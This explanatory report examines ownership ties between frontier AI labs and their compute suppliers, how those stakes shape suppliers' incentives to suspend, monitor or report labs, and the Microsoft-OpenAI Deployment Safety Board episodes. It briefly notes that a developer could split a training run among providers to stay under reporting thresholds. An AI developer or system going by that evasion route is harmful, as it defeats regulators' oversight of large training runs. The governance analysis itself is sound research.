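# Ownership Ties Between Frontier AI Labs and Their Chip, Cloud and Power Suppliers

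## Who supplies frontier AI labs, and what checks suppliers could provide

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceX), train the most capable general AI models. One of their largest costs is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train models and run them for users. Most labs get compute from other companies, many of which now own shares in the labs they supply, lend to them or guarantee their debts. A few labs, and some of the people who run them, also hold stakes in suppliers.

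Ownership ties between AI labs and their suppliers interest investors and competition authorities, but they also matter for safety, because a lab that wants to cut corners still depends on suppliers for its computers. A supplier could refuse to serve the lab, set conditions, monitor what it does or report it to an authority. Any of these actions is a supplier check. A supplier that owns part of the lab has an incentive to be lenient, but it may also know more about the lab and have more influence over it than an ordinary seller. Which effect is stronger probably varies from deal to deal.

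### From the lithography machine to the lab

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A lab depends on at least six companies for each unit it uses.

The supply chain for AI chips starts with the Dutch firm ASML, which builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. No other company makes these machines, as The Edge Singapore noted in its report on ASML's third-quarter 2025 results.

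The machines go to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives Taiwan's TSMC 72.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Those shares cover every sort of chip, including cheap ones for televisions, so they understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for advanced processes alone at about 90% in 2020. TSMC's lead is less secure in the newest generation. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had devices on the market with the latest "2-nanometre" process early in 2026, months before TSMC's first was due. Buyers have not gained much from this so far. TSMC's lines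 for the two previous generations had no free capacity in the second quarter, and supply-chain sources told Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, that the company is asserting its bargaining power increasingly openly.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. Three companies sell nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. These shares change quickly. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, and the broker Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter (Kwon, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026).

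AI chip companies usually design their chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Nvidia and AMD both do this, while Broadcom helps large data-centre operators design their own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Google is the main exception to this reliance on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on its in-house TPU chips. Just under a fifth of the world's AI compute is therefore on chips that Google designed and kept.

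Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the processors into racks, which a cloud company or other data-centre operator installs. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The last input is electricity, which is the least concentrated nationally because many utilities and generators sell it. Local supply is often concentrated, however, because in much of the United States a single utility holds the right to supply a given area. OpenAI's computing fleet drew on 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

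At the end of the chain stands the lab. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) offers these median estimates for December 2025, all with wide margins:

| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
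| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent, Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | Itself, now SpaceX |

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that a rule applied there reaches nearly every lab. Lithography, advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory clearly qualify. Chip design also qualifies, with the large exception of Google, which designs its own chips. The cloud stage is a weaker chokepoint than the 71% figure suggests, because the remaining owners worldwide held over two and a half times as much compute as OpenAI was using, though it was spread across many firms, some of them Chinese.

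### The kinds of tie

Suppliers and labs have joined their fortunes in several ways, which differ in what they give the holder.

- An equity stake is ownership of shares. Voting shares let the holder take part in electing directors, so an investor with 20% of a lab's votes casts a fifth of them. Non-voting shares carry a claim on the company's value and no such say; Amazon and Google hold shares of this kind in Anthropic.
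- A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, often earned by meeting purchase targets. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, which OpenAI earns in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.
- A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon first put money into Anthropic this way, in 2023.
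- A backstop is a promise to pay, or to buy unused capacity, if another company cannot. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave fails to sell to others.
- A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. A lab that has reserved $10 billion of compute for the year and stops training for three months still owes $10 billion.
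- A board seat gives a vote on the company's main decisions. An observer seat lets its holder attend and read the papers without voting, as Microsoft's representative could at OpenAI until July 2024. When one person serves as director or officer of two companies, or one company's representative sits on another's board, the two have a board interlock.

In a cross-holding, two trading partners each own, or may acquire, shares in the other. Common ownership means that one investor holds stakes in several competitors, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Anthropic. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses some 13,000 public documents to draw a network of about 9,700 organisations. It points out that once links between companies form a closed loop, it no longer makes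 sense to call one of them upstream of another. It also warns that public documents leave out private deals, so any inventory of ties is a minimum.

A large stake in a frontier AI lab often does not give the investor control. Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and secured a claim on roughly 49% of its future profits, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, but it had no vote on the board that governed OpenAI. Conversely, a cloud company with no shares in a lab can stop its work within the hour if the contract lets the company suspend the lab's account, and a lender can write conditions into a loan. Finding out who could stop a lab therefore requires reading the voting rights and contracts, because the size of a stake mostly shows who would lose money if the lab were stopped.

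### Why compute looked governable

Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling, counting or monitoring access to compute. Two papers from early 2024 set out the standard version of the idea. Sastry and colleagues wrote the first, and five of its nineteen authors, including the lead author, worked at OpenAI.

They start from the three technical ingredients of an AI system, which are data, algorithms and compute. Once somebody has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and attempts to hold such things back tend to fail; the US government tried with the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Hardware behaves differently in four respects:

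- It is detectable. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building with heavy cooling and power lines.
- It is excludable. Whoever has physical possession of a chip can cut others off from it, in the crudest case by pulling the plug, and two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at once.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.
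- Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government has only a few companies to deal with.

Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that governments could see who is building what, steer compute towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules by withholding compute. They want such controls to cover training as well as the finished product, because a trained model is easy to steal or share and individual copies run on fairly little hardware, so controls that begin after training may come too late.

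The paper lists several limits to this argument. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and controls give people a reason to evade them and can concentrate power in whoever operates them. A more important limit here is that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, so the building's owner has to check and report that.

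In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare cloud companies to banks, which governments require to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transfers. They argue that a cloud company could secure a lab's models against theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers report, and enforce rules by restricting access.

Cloud providers could help verify compliance with a law that requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. The lab would tell its provider what it plans to run, and the provider would compare this with its own billing and hardware data. Those data are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from serving users and to estimate the number of operations. If the lab had declared several small models but the data looked like one large one, the provider would flag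 the case to the regulator. Under a stricter version, the provider would withhold the chips until the lab proved that it had given notice.

According to the same paper, a provider without direct access to a lab's code and data could not check which training data the lab used or whether it ran a particular safety test. The provider also could not switch off a single model. Suspending a whole account is simple, and providers already do it routinely. Suspension is therefore the tool that works best today, but it is also the least selective, and a provider will be most reluctant to use it on its largest customer.

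Developers could also split a training run among several providers to stay under a threshold, so Heim and colleagues call for standardised reports that a regulator can add up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had signed with Amazon and Google in addition to its older suppliers. The concern has therefore grown, since no single provider could count OpenAI's total compute use.

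The 2024 paper names the partnerships between cloud companies and labs (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon and Google with Anthropic) and argues that the rules should cover them. It otherwise treats them as a matter of competition policy, which it leaves outside its scope. Neither the rules' coverage nor competition policy settles whether a cloud company would police a lab as strictly if it owned part of that lab.

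Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, but they have done little to make suppliers police their customers. The main legal example in Heim and colleagues was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which provided for reports on large training runs and identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and keep the ability to shut down their computing. The state's later law, SB 53 of 2025, and the European Union's AI Act both impose extra duties on models trained with large amounts of compute, but those duties fall on the developer. Export controls on chips, aimed mainly at China, are the only part of compute governance that binds suppliers directly on a large scale.

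### What each supplier could do

Unless a statute grants it more, a supplier has only the powers that contract and general law give it. Heim and colleagues identified these powers for cloud companies. Other suppliers' powers follow from ordinary commercial law and utility regulation.

| Supplier | Checks within its reach | Source of the power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker (ASML) | Refuse to sell or service machines | Sales and service contracts, export licences | Deals with foundries and has no view of labs |
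| Foundry (TSMC) and memory makers | Refuse or delay orders, ask who the final customer is | Freedom to allocate capacity, contract terms | Each chip may serve many users |
| Chip designer (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google) | Decide who gets chips first, restrict resale, withhold software and support | Sales contracts, software licences | Little hold over hardware after the sale |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Verify identity, estimate compute, slow or suspend service, report | Terms of service, possession of the chips | Cannot see code or data; long contracts |
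| Power company | Disconnect for breach of supply terms, set conditions on new connections | Regulated tariff or private contract | A utility's duty to serve |

An American company may generally choose its customers, within the bounds of competition law, but once it has signed a contract, it needs a clause that allows it to suspend service. A cloud provider whose terms don't cover safety testing would struggle to justify suspending a lab for skipping a test, and might owe damages. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies write safety conditions into their terms of service, which they could then enforce without waiting for a government. Cloud contracts also normally promise confidentiality, which limits what providers can report. Heim and colleagues expect that in many cases providers will keep their records to themselves until a warrant or some other legal authority requires disclosure.

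Power companies have the least freedom to refuse a lab. A regulated utility must normally serve any customer in its territory that meets the approved terms, which do not cover a lab's conduct. An independent generator selling under a private contract is freer to choose its customers.

Of a lab's suppliers, the cloud operator can best observe what the lab is doing and can respond fastest. Cloud companies are also prominent shareholders in the labs.

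### Labs that own their compute

Google DeepMind has no outside cloud supplier. Google owns the data centres, designs most of the chips in them and owns the lab outright. xAI was also largely its own supplier. Epoch AI notes that, before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used. These are the closest ownership ties a lab can have with its supplier, while a minority stake falls somewhere near the middle of the range. Heim and colleagues say that a company supplying its own compute should not escape the rules by labelling its use internal. Applying the rules would give a regulator the company's records, but those records would come from the company under scrutiny. An independent commercial check on DeepMind could come only from further up the supply chain, from TSMC or the memory makers, which can see little of what any lab does.

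Google and xAI also supply compute to others. Google rents compute to Anthropic, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A lab that supplies a rival has a competitive motive to refuse service, which makes it harder to interpret a refusal as a safety measure. More labs may also come to own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning some of their compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. Buying chips outright reduces the share of a lab's compute that a cloud operator can withhold.

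### Three questions for every tie

Many ties between labs and suppliers matter only to their investors. Three questions pick out the ones that matter for safety.

1. Does the tie change what it costs the lab to keep a safety commitment, such as a promise to hold back a model until it passes its tests? Payment schedules, purchase targets and loan terms are the places to look.
2. Does it affect rules that work through a chokepoint? A tie might give a chip or cloud company a reason to resist such a rule or to interpret it loosely, or it might make the lab's use of compute easier to trace.
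3. Does it leave the supplier free to refuse, report or slow the lab? That depends on what its contracts and the law allow, and on how much of its own money it would lose by acting.

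## How owning part of a customer changes a supplier's incentives

A supplier that suspends a lab or reports it to a regulator gives up money. An ordinary seller loses the profit on whatever the lab stops buying, and a seller that also holds shares in the lab loses on those too. Acting can bring gains as well. The supplier may avoid liability, protect its reputation or help a product of its own that competes with the lab's. If it cares only about profit, it will act when

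gain > m × lost sales + a × lost lab value

where m is its profit margin on sales to the lab and a is the fraction of the lab it owns. Real executives also have lawyers and consciences, so the rule is better at showing which way a stake pushes than at predicting what a company will do.

### What a check costs the supplier

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose that suspending a lab would cost a supplier $10 billion of sales at a 60% margin, or $6 billion of profit. Suppose also that the supplier owns 14.6% of the lab, which is worth $1.5 trillion, and that the suspension lowers the lab's value by 10%, or $150 billion. The supplier's share of that loss is $21.9 billion. It therefore needs a gain of more than $27.9 billion to justify the suspension, while a supplier with no shares needs a gain of more than $6 billion.

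| Stake in the lab | Cost at a 30% margin | Cost at a 60% margin | Cost at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 5% | $10.5 billion | $13.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 14.6% | $24.9 billion | $27.9 billion | $29.4 billion |
| 30% | $48.0 billion | $51.0 billion | $52.5 billion |

At a 60% margin, a supplier with a stake above 4% loses more on its shares than on the lost sales. The margin matters much less than the size of the stake. Raising the margin from 30% to 75% adds $4.5 billion to the supplier's loss, as much as three more percentage points of ownership would.

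The lost-sales figure may be too high because, when compute is scarce, a supplier can sell the same chips or server time to somebody else. A supplier without shares could then refuse a lab at almost no cost, while a part-owner would still face the $21.9 billion loss on its shares. The 10% fall in the lab's value is a guess. A lab that could move to another supplier within weeks would lose far less, but the suspension also wouldn't restrain it much.

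A stake makes the biggest proportional difference to quiet checks on a lab, such as reporting it to an authority. A report might not lose the supplier any sales. But if it lowers the lab's value by 2%, the supplier that owns 14.6% loses about $4.4 billion, while a supplier with no stake loses nothing, apart from any damages for breaking confidentiality.

### When a stake makes a supplier more careful

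So far the rule counts only what the check does to the lab's value today. Shares also lose value when a lab has a serious accident, and a part-owner has a reason to prevent that which an ordinary seller mostly lacks. Say the check costs a fraction c of the lab's value, lowers the probability of an accident by q, and the accident would destroy a fraction D of that value. The stake then adds

a × lab value × (q × D − c)

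to the supplier's case for acting. A larger stake makes this number bigger, but it doesn't change whether the number is positive or negative. That depends on whether the check is good for the lab's shareholders as a group.

Suppose an accident would destroy 80% of the lab's value and the check still costs 10%. The check breaks even if it lowers the probability of an accident by 12.5 percentage points. If the reduction is 5 points, the check lowers the expected value of the supplier's 14.6% stake by about $13 billion, which gives the supplier a reason not to act. If the reduction is 20 points, the check raises the stake's expected value by the same amount, which more than covers the $6 billion of lost profit on sales.

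Few checks reduce risk by 12.5 percentage points, but many cost much less than 10% of a lab's value. A supplier might insist that a lab protect its models against theft, at a cost of 0.1% of the lab's value. This is worth it to shareholders if it lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by one in 800. Ownership probably does make a supplier better at overseeing a lab when precautions are cheap and the disasters they prevent would ruin the lab.

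By contrast, the owner might bear only a small share of any harm to outsiders. If criminals used the lab's model to do $500 billion of damage and the lab's value fell by 2%, the owner's 14.6% stake would lose about $4.4 billion, less than 1% of the damage. Courts might make the lab pay more, but however large the damage, the owner could lose no more through its shares than they are worth, which is $219 billion here.

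A stake gives the supplier the same interests as the lab's other shareholders. That helps when the lab's managers are careless with the company's future, but not when taking a risk is good for shareholders and bad for everyone else, which is when the public most needs an outside check.

### Rights to profit and rights to vote

Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, distinguish between two things a shareholding can bring, a claim on the company's profits (financial interest) and power over its decisions (control). A financial interest in a customer changes how the supplier runs its own business, while control changes how the customer is run.

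The decision rule depends only on the supplier's financial stake in the customer, so non-voting shares like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic make a check as expensive as voting shares of the same value would.

The closest formal relative of the rule is a model by Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018), in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*. Foreclosure here means refusing to supply a customer's rival. In the model two competing firms buy inputs from several suppliers, and each firm earns more when it has more inputs and its rival has fewer. An independent supplier sells to both. Now let one supplier buy a fraction α of the first firm. If it cuts off the second, the first firm gains G and the supplier loses L on its own sales. The supplier cuts off the rival only if

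α × G ≥ L

The supplier needs no votes to do this, because it decides whether to sell. A supplier that owned all of the first firm would need only G ≥ L, so a partial stake makes foreclosure less likely than a full merger would.

With the numbers used earlier, suppose a supplier owns 14.6% of lab A and would lose $6 billion by refusing to serve lab B. If the refusal adds $50 billion to A's value, the supplier's stake rises by $7.3 billion, so it gains $1.3 billion overall, even if B has done nothing unsafe. A stake in one lab gives a supplier a reason to be lenient with that lab and harsh with its rivals, so its refusal to serve a rival is weak evidence that the rival did something dangerous.

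The incentives look worse when the customer owns part of the supplier. If the customer controls the supplier with a stake α, it will cut off its rival whenever its gain G is at least α × L, its share of the supplier's loss. Here a smaller controlling stake makes foreclosure more attractive, because the supplier's other shareholders bear the rest of the loss. A firm can also gain control with well under half the shares. Levy and colleagues cite News Corp, which gained de facto control of the satellite broadcaster DirecTV in 2003 through a 34% stake in Hughes Electronics. A lab with that kind of control could use a supplier against the lab's competitors, and presumably could also stop the supplier from checking the lab itself.

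The evidence from other industries mostly fits the theory. Levy and colleagues cite several studies finding that cable companies that owned television networks tended to exclude other networks. They also cite a railway case that doesn't fit. Chicago Northwestern's share price rose on news that made it more likely that Union Pacific would gain control of it, which is odd if investors expected Union Pacific to use the line to shut out competitors. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* presents another model, in which a part-owner's incentive to foreclose can be stronger than, equal to or weaker than a fully merged company's, depending on how well the law stops the part-owner from extracting profit at other shareholders' expense.

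### Owning several competitors: the evidence from airlines

WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides* (2026) counted about 90 venture firms and money managers with stakes in both companies, which is about 42% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. Some suppliers also own stakes in both labs. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have done so and signed large supply contracts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

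Economists have long suspected that common ownership weakens competition. If the same people own two rivals, they lose little when a customer switches from one to the other, so neither company has much reason to cut prices. The best-known test is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014; final version 2018), which studies American airlines.

Azar and colleagues mainly use an index that extends the standard measure of market concentration, which squares each company's market share and sums the squares. On the standard measure, a route split evenly between two airlines scores 0.5. For each pair of airlines, the extended index also multiplies their market shares by the weight each would give the other's profits because of their shared owners, and adds the results. If both weights were 0.4, this would add 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. They found that counting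 common ownership raised airline concentration by ten times the increase that antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. Fares on a route rose when common ownership on that route rose. The pattern held when they used only the ownership changes that came from a merger of two large asset managers.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, replied that the measure combines ownership with market shares, and that the market shares produce the result. They built one version with real market shares and made-up ownership, and another with real ownership and made-up market shares. Only the first was associated with higher fares. They add two objections in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022), a summary of the work. The link between the measure and fares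 loses statistical significance if shareholders influence managers by threatening to sell rather than by voting. It also weakens considerably if shareholders of a bankrupt airline lose control of it, which matters because at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied.

Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022). If two airlines split a route equally and one leaves, the critics' version of the measure sets the departed airline's share to zero but keeps the survivor's at 50%, so the measure changes even though nobody's ownership did. When Azar's team used only airlines present in both periods, ownership again predicted fares. A rise of 0.1 in the average weight on rivals' profits was associated with fares roughly 0.6% to 0.85% higher.

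The reply looks right about the test with made-up market shares, since anyone can work through the example by hand. But fixing that test doesn't address the objections over voting and bankruptcy. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, says that knowledge of how ownership turns into control is unsettled. According to the consultancy Bates White, where he and Keith Waehrer are partners, the two also warned that the usual method could easily find a link between common ownership and prices where none exists.

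For AI suppliers, the most useful later study is probably Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. They separate owners' holdings within the airline industry from their holdings in other industries. Fares rose with the first and fell with the second. In their model, a company's markup over cost is proportional to

s + (1 − s) × λ(same industry) − λ(other industries)

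where s is its market share and each λ is the average weight it puts on other companies' profits. An owner with holdings elsewhere wants the industry to expand, because expansion helps those other companies. If both weights rise equally, the markup falls.

Owners with stakes in many companies may also care about some of the harms a company does to outsiders, because those outsiders include other companies they own. Azar and Vives point to research in which common owners successfully pressed oil companies to adopt carbon targets. An index fund that owns a slice of the whole economy has some of this motive, but a chip company that holds only its own business and stakes in a few labs has much less.

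### Less racing, or more spending on compute

When a supplier owns shares in competing labs, it loses less money by acting as a check on one of them. In the earlier example, a supplier that owns 14.6% of a lab loses $21.9 billion on its shares when it suspends that lab. If $100 billion of the lab's lost value moves to a rival in which the supplier holds 10%, the supplier gains $10 billion there, and its net loss falls to $11.9 billion. The supplier also has less to gain from helping either lab win, because its shares in the other would lose value.

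*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much this could matter. In its model, three labs each choose how much compute to use for research. Finishing first improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The race runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

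The difference arises because a competing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and it wants to take the prize from the others. Someone who owned all three labs would count the full hazard and wouldn't care which one won. An investor with an equal stake in each lab and no other business would want the same slow pace, because holding only part of each lab reduces the investor's gains and losses in the same proportion. The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario. Gan also runs the model at 25%, where the common rule lowers the chance to about 4%.

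An older race model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) works in a similar way. Its "enmity" term, e, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the expected payoff with n firms as the probability of avoiding disaster multiplied by [1/n + (1 − e) × (n − 1)/n]. With three firms, avoiding disaster is worth three times as much at zero enmity as at full enmity. Common ownership could lower e, at least for the owner.

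It is debatable whether less competition means more safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies in a race invest less in responsible development because speed is worth more to them. But in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies also compete on safety, which raises their safety investment even though competition lowers the profits that fund it.

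A bigger problem with applying any of this to suppliers is that, in Gan's model, the stock of compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and compute that leaves research goes to serving customers. A slower race therefore doesn't reduce a chip seller's sales, and the model doesn't count service revenue either. In practice, the race is a large part of why labs buy so many chips. A supplier with stakes in several labs resembles the owner in Azar and Vives with holdings in another industry, except that the other industry is the supplier's own main business. It may want all the labs to grow and spend, and care little which one leads. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that an ordinary investor presses a company to spend less on infrastructure, and that this pressure disappears when the investor also sells the infrastructure.

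A supplier might invest in rival labs either to reduce racing between them or to increase its own sales, so the investments alone don't show which motive is stronger, but their terms might. A supplier that mainly wanted less racing would let every lab it partly owned postpone purchases while the lab tested a model, and would accept the lost revenue. If it mainly wanted sales, it would make its investments depend on minimum purchases.

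If a lab pauses and its supplier immediately offers the idle compute to a rival lab, the supplier is probably after sales. Slowing one lab alone doesn't achieve much. In Gan's model, when just one of the three labs adopts the slow pace, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%. The lab that falls behind may also take more risks, as participants did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

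A supplier's lobbying could show more clearly whether it wants the labs it partly owns to race less or to buy more compute. A supplier with either aim could support a rule requiring every lab to run longer safety tests, since the tests also use compute, but only one that wanted less racing would support a cap on training compute. Comparing suppliers with venture firms that own stakes in the same labs but sell no compute would also help. If the venture firms supported a cap and the suppliers opposed it, the suppliers' interest in selling compute would be the likely reason.

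Any such comparison will be rough. The airline study used thousands of fares on many routes over 14 years, while there are only a handful of frontier labs and each deal is different. Investors with stakes in both labs may also have little power to act on their preferences, because WIRED reports that they get less inside information and less influence. Board papers and internal emails about a lab's decision to delay a model would probably be better evidence than a regression.

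## Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has been OpenAI's main supplier of compute since 2019 and owns about a quarter of the company. For a time it also had a formal role, rare for a supplier, in deciding whether OpenAI's new models were safe to release. Many of their private dealings became public in spring 2026, when OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk took the company, its leaders and Microsoft to trial in Oakland, California. He accused them of turning a charity into a business that enriched insiders and Microsoft.

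### From discounted computing to a quarter of the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the Musk-Altman trial that Microsoft first sold OpenAI cloud services at a discount, hoping for some marketing benefit. OpenAI's researchers soon wanted far more computing power than donations could buy. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told the court, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and committed another $10 billion in 2023, bringing its total to about $13 billion.

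Each deal combined money with technology. Microsoft built supercomputers for OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud supplier. In return, it got an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's models (OpenAI could sell its own too), a capped share of future profits and a share of revenue. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* puts the revenue share at 20%. Planning documents from early 2023 set a $92 billion target for Microsoft's return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

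Microsoft also obtained rights that an ordinary cloud company lacks. It could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number due to rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees, and it could take part in "major decisions" affecting how it commercialised the technology. Microsoft was much better placed than most suppliers to notice a lab cutting corners, because it had a licence to the models and its own staff inside OpenAI.

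Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. As a result, Microsoft's own AI teams went short of computers.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that company's board. Microsoft exchanged its capped profit share for roughly 27% of the shares, then worth about $135 billion, with no cap on their returns. New investors have since diluted the holding. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 gives it as approximately 25%, treating everything convertible into shares as already converted. Some sources still give the older figure, including *Who Owns ChatGPT?*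 (Pritchard, 2026).

The other terms changed too. Several once depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

| | Deals of 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial claim | Capped share of profits, eventually about 49% | About 27% of shares, uncapped | About 25% of shares by June 2026 |
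| Cloud supply | Exclusive until January 2025, then first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal; OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion more | Primary partner; OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, but excludes AGI | Exclusive, to 2032, includes models built after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Reported at 20% | Until a panel confirms AGI | To 2030, same percentage, with a total cap |

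*The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) announced the amended agreement and is the source for the last column, except for the 25% figure, which comes from the annual report. Before the amendment, OpenAI had agreed to run some of its work on Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might contest the deal but took no legal action (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Within months it had given up the exclusive rights it might have sued over. This is roughly what one would expect of a large shareholder, since Microsoft's stake gains value when OpenAI raises money and finds more compute. Microsoft may also have lacked the capacity to meet OpenAI's demand by itself, which would have made exclusivity less valuable to it than it looked.

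### The Deployment Safety Board

By late 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks. Models were meant to have the board's approval before public release, which on paper is the strongest kind of check a supplier can have on a lab. Neither company appears to have published the board's rules, so it is hard to know whether Microsoft's members could have blocked a release that OpenAI wanted.

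In the best-documented breach, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the joint board's approval. The test used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and said the board had approved it only later. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in her 2025 book *The Optimist* that OpenAI's own directors learned of the breach when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't mentioned it.

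On OpenAI's side, Hagey reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, and that when one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found it had approved only one. In a recorded deposition that jurors saw in 2026, Mira Murati said that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman had not been truthful with her about whether a later model needed the joint board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

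In India, Microsoft released the model itself, so ownership alone doesn't explain what went wrong. Owning shares gives a supplier a reason to be lenient with a lab, but Microsoft could release the model because its licence gave it a working copy, and it wanted Bing to catch up with Google. A cloud company that only rents out servers would have no model to release. Once Microsoft held the model, it needed oversight too, and the joint board had no evident means of stopping either of the companies that staffed it.

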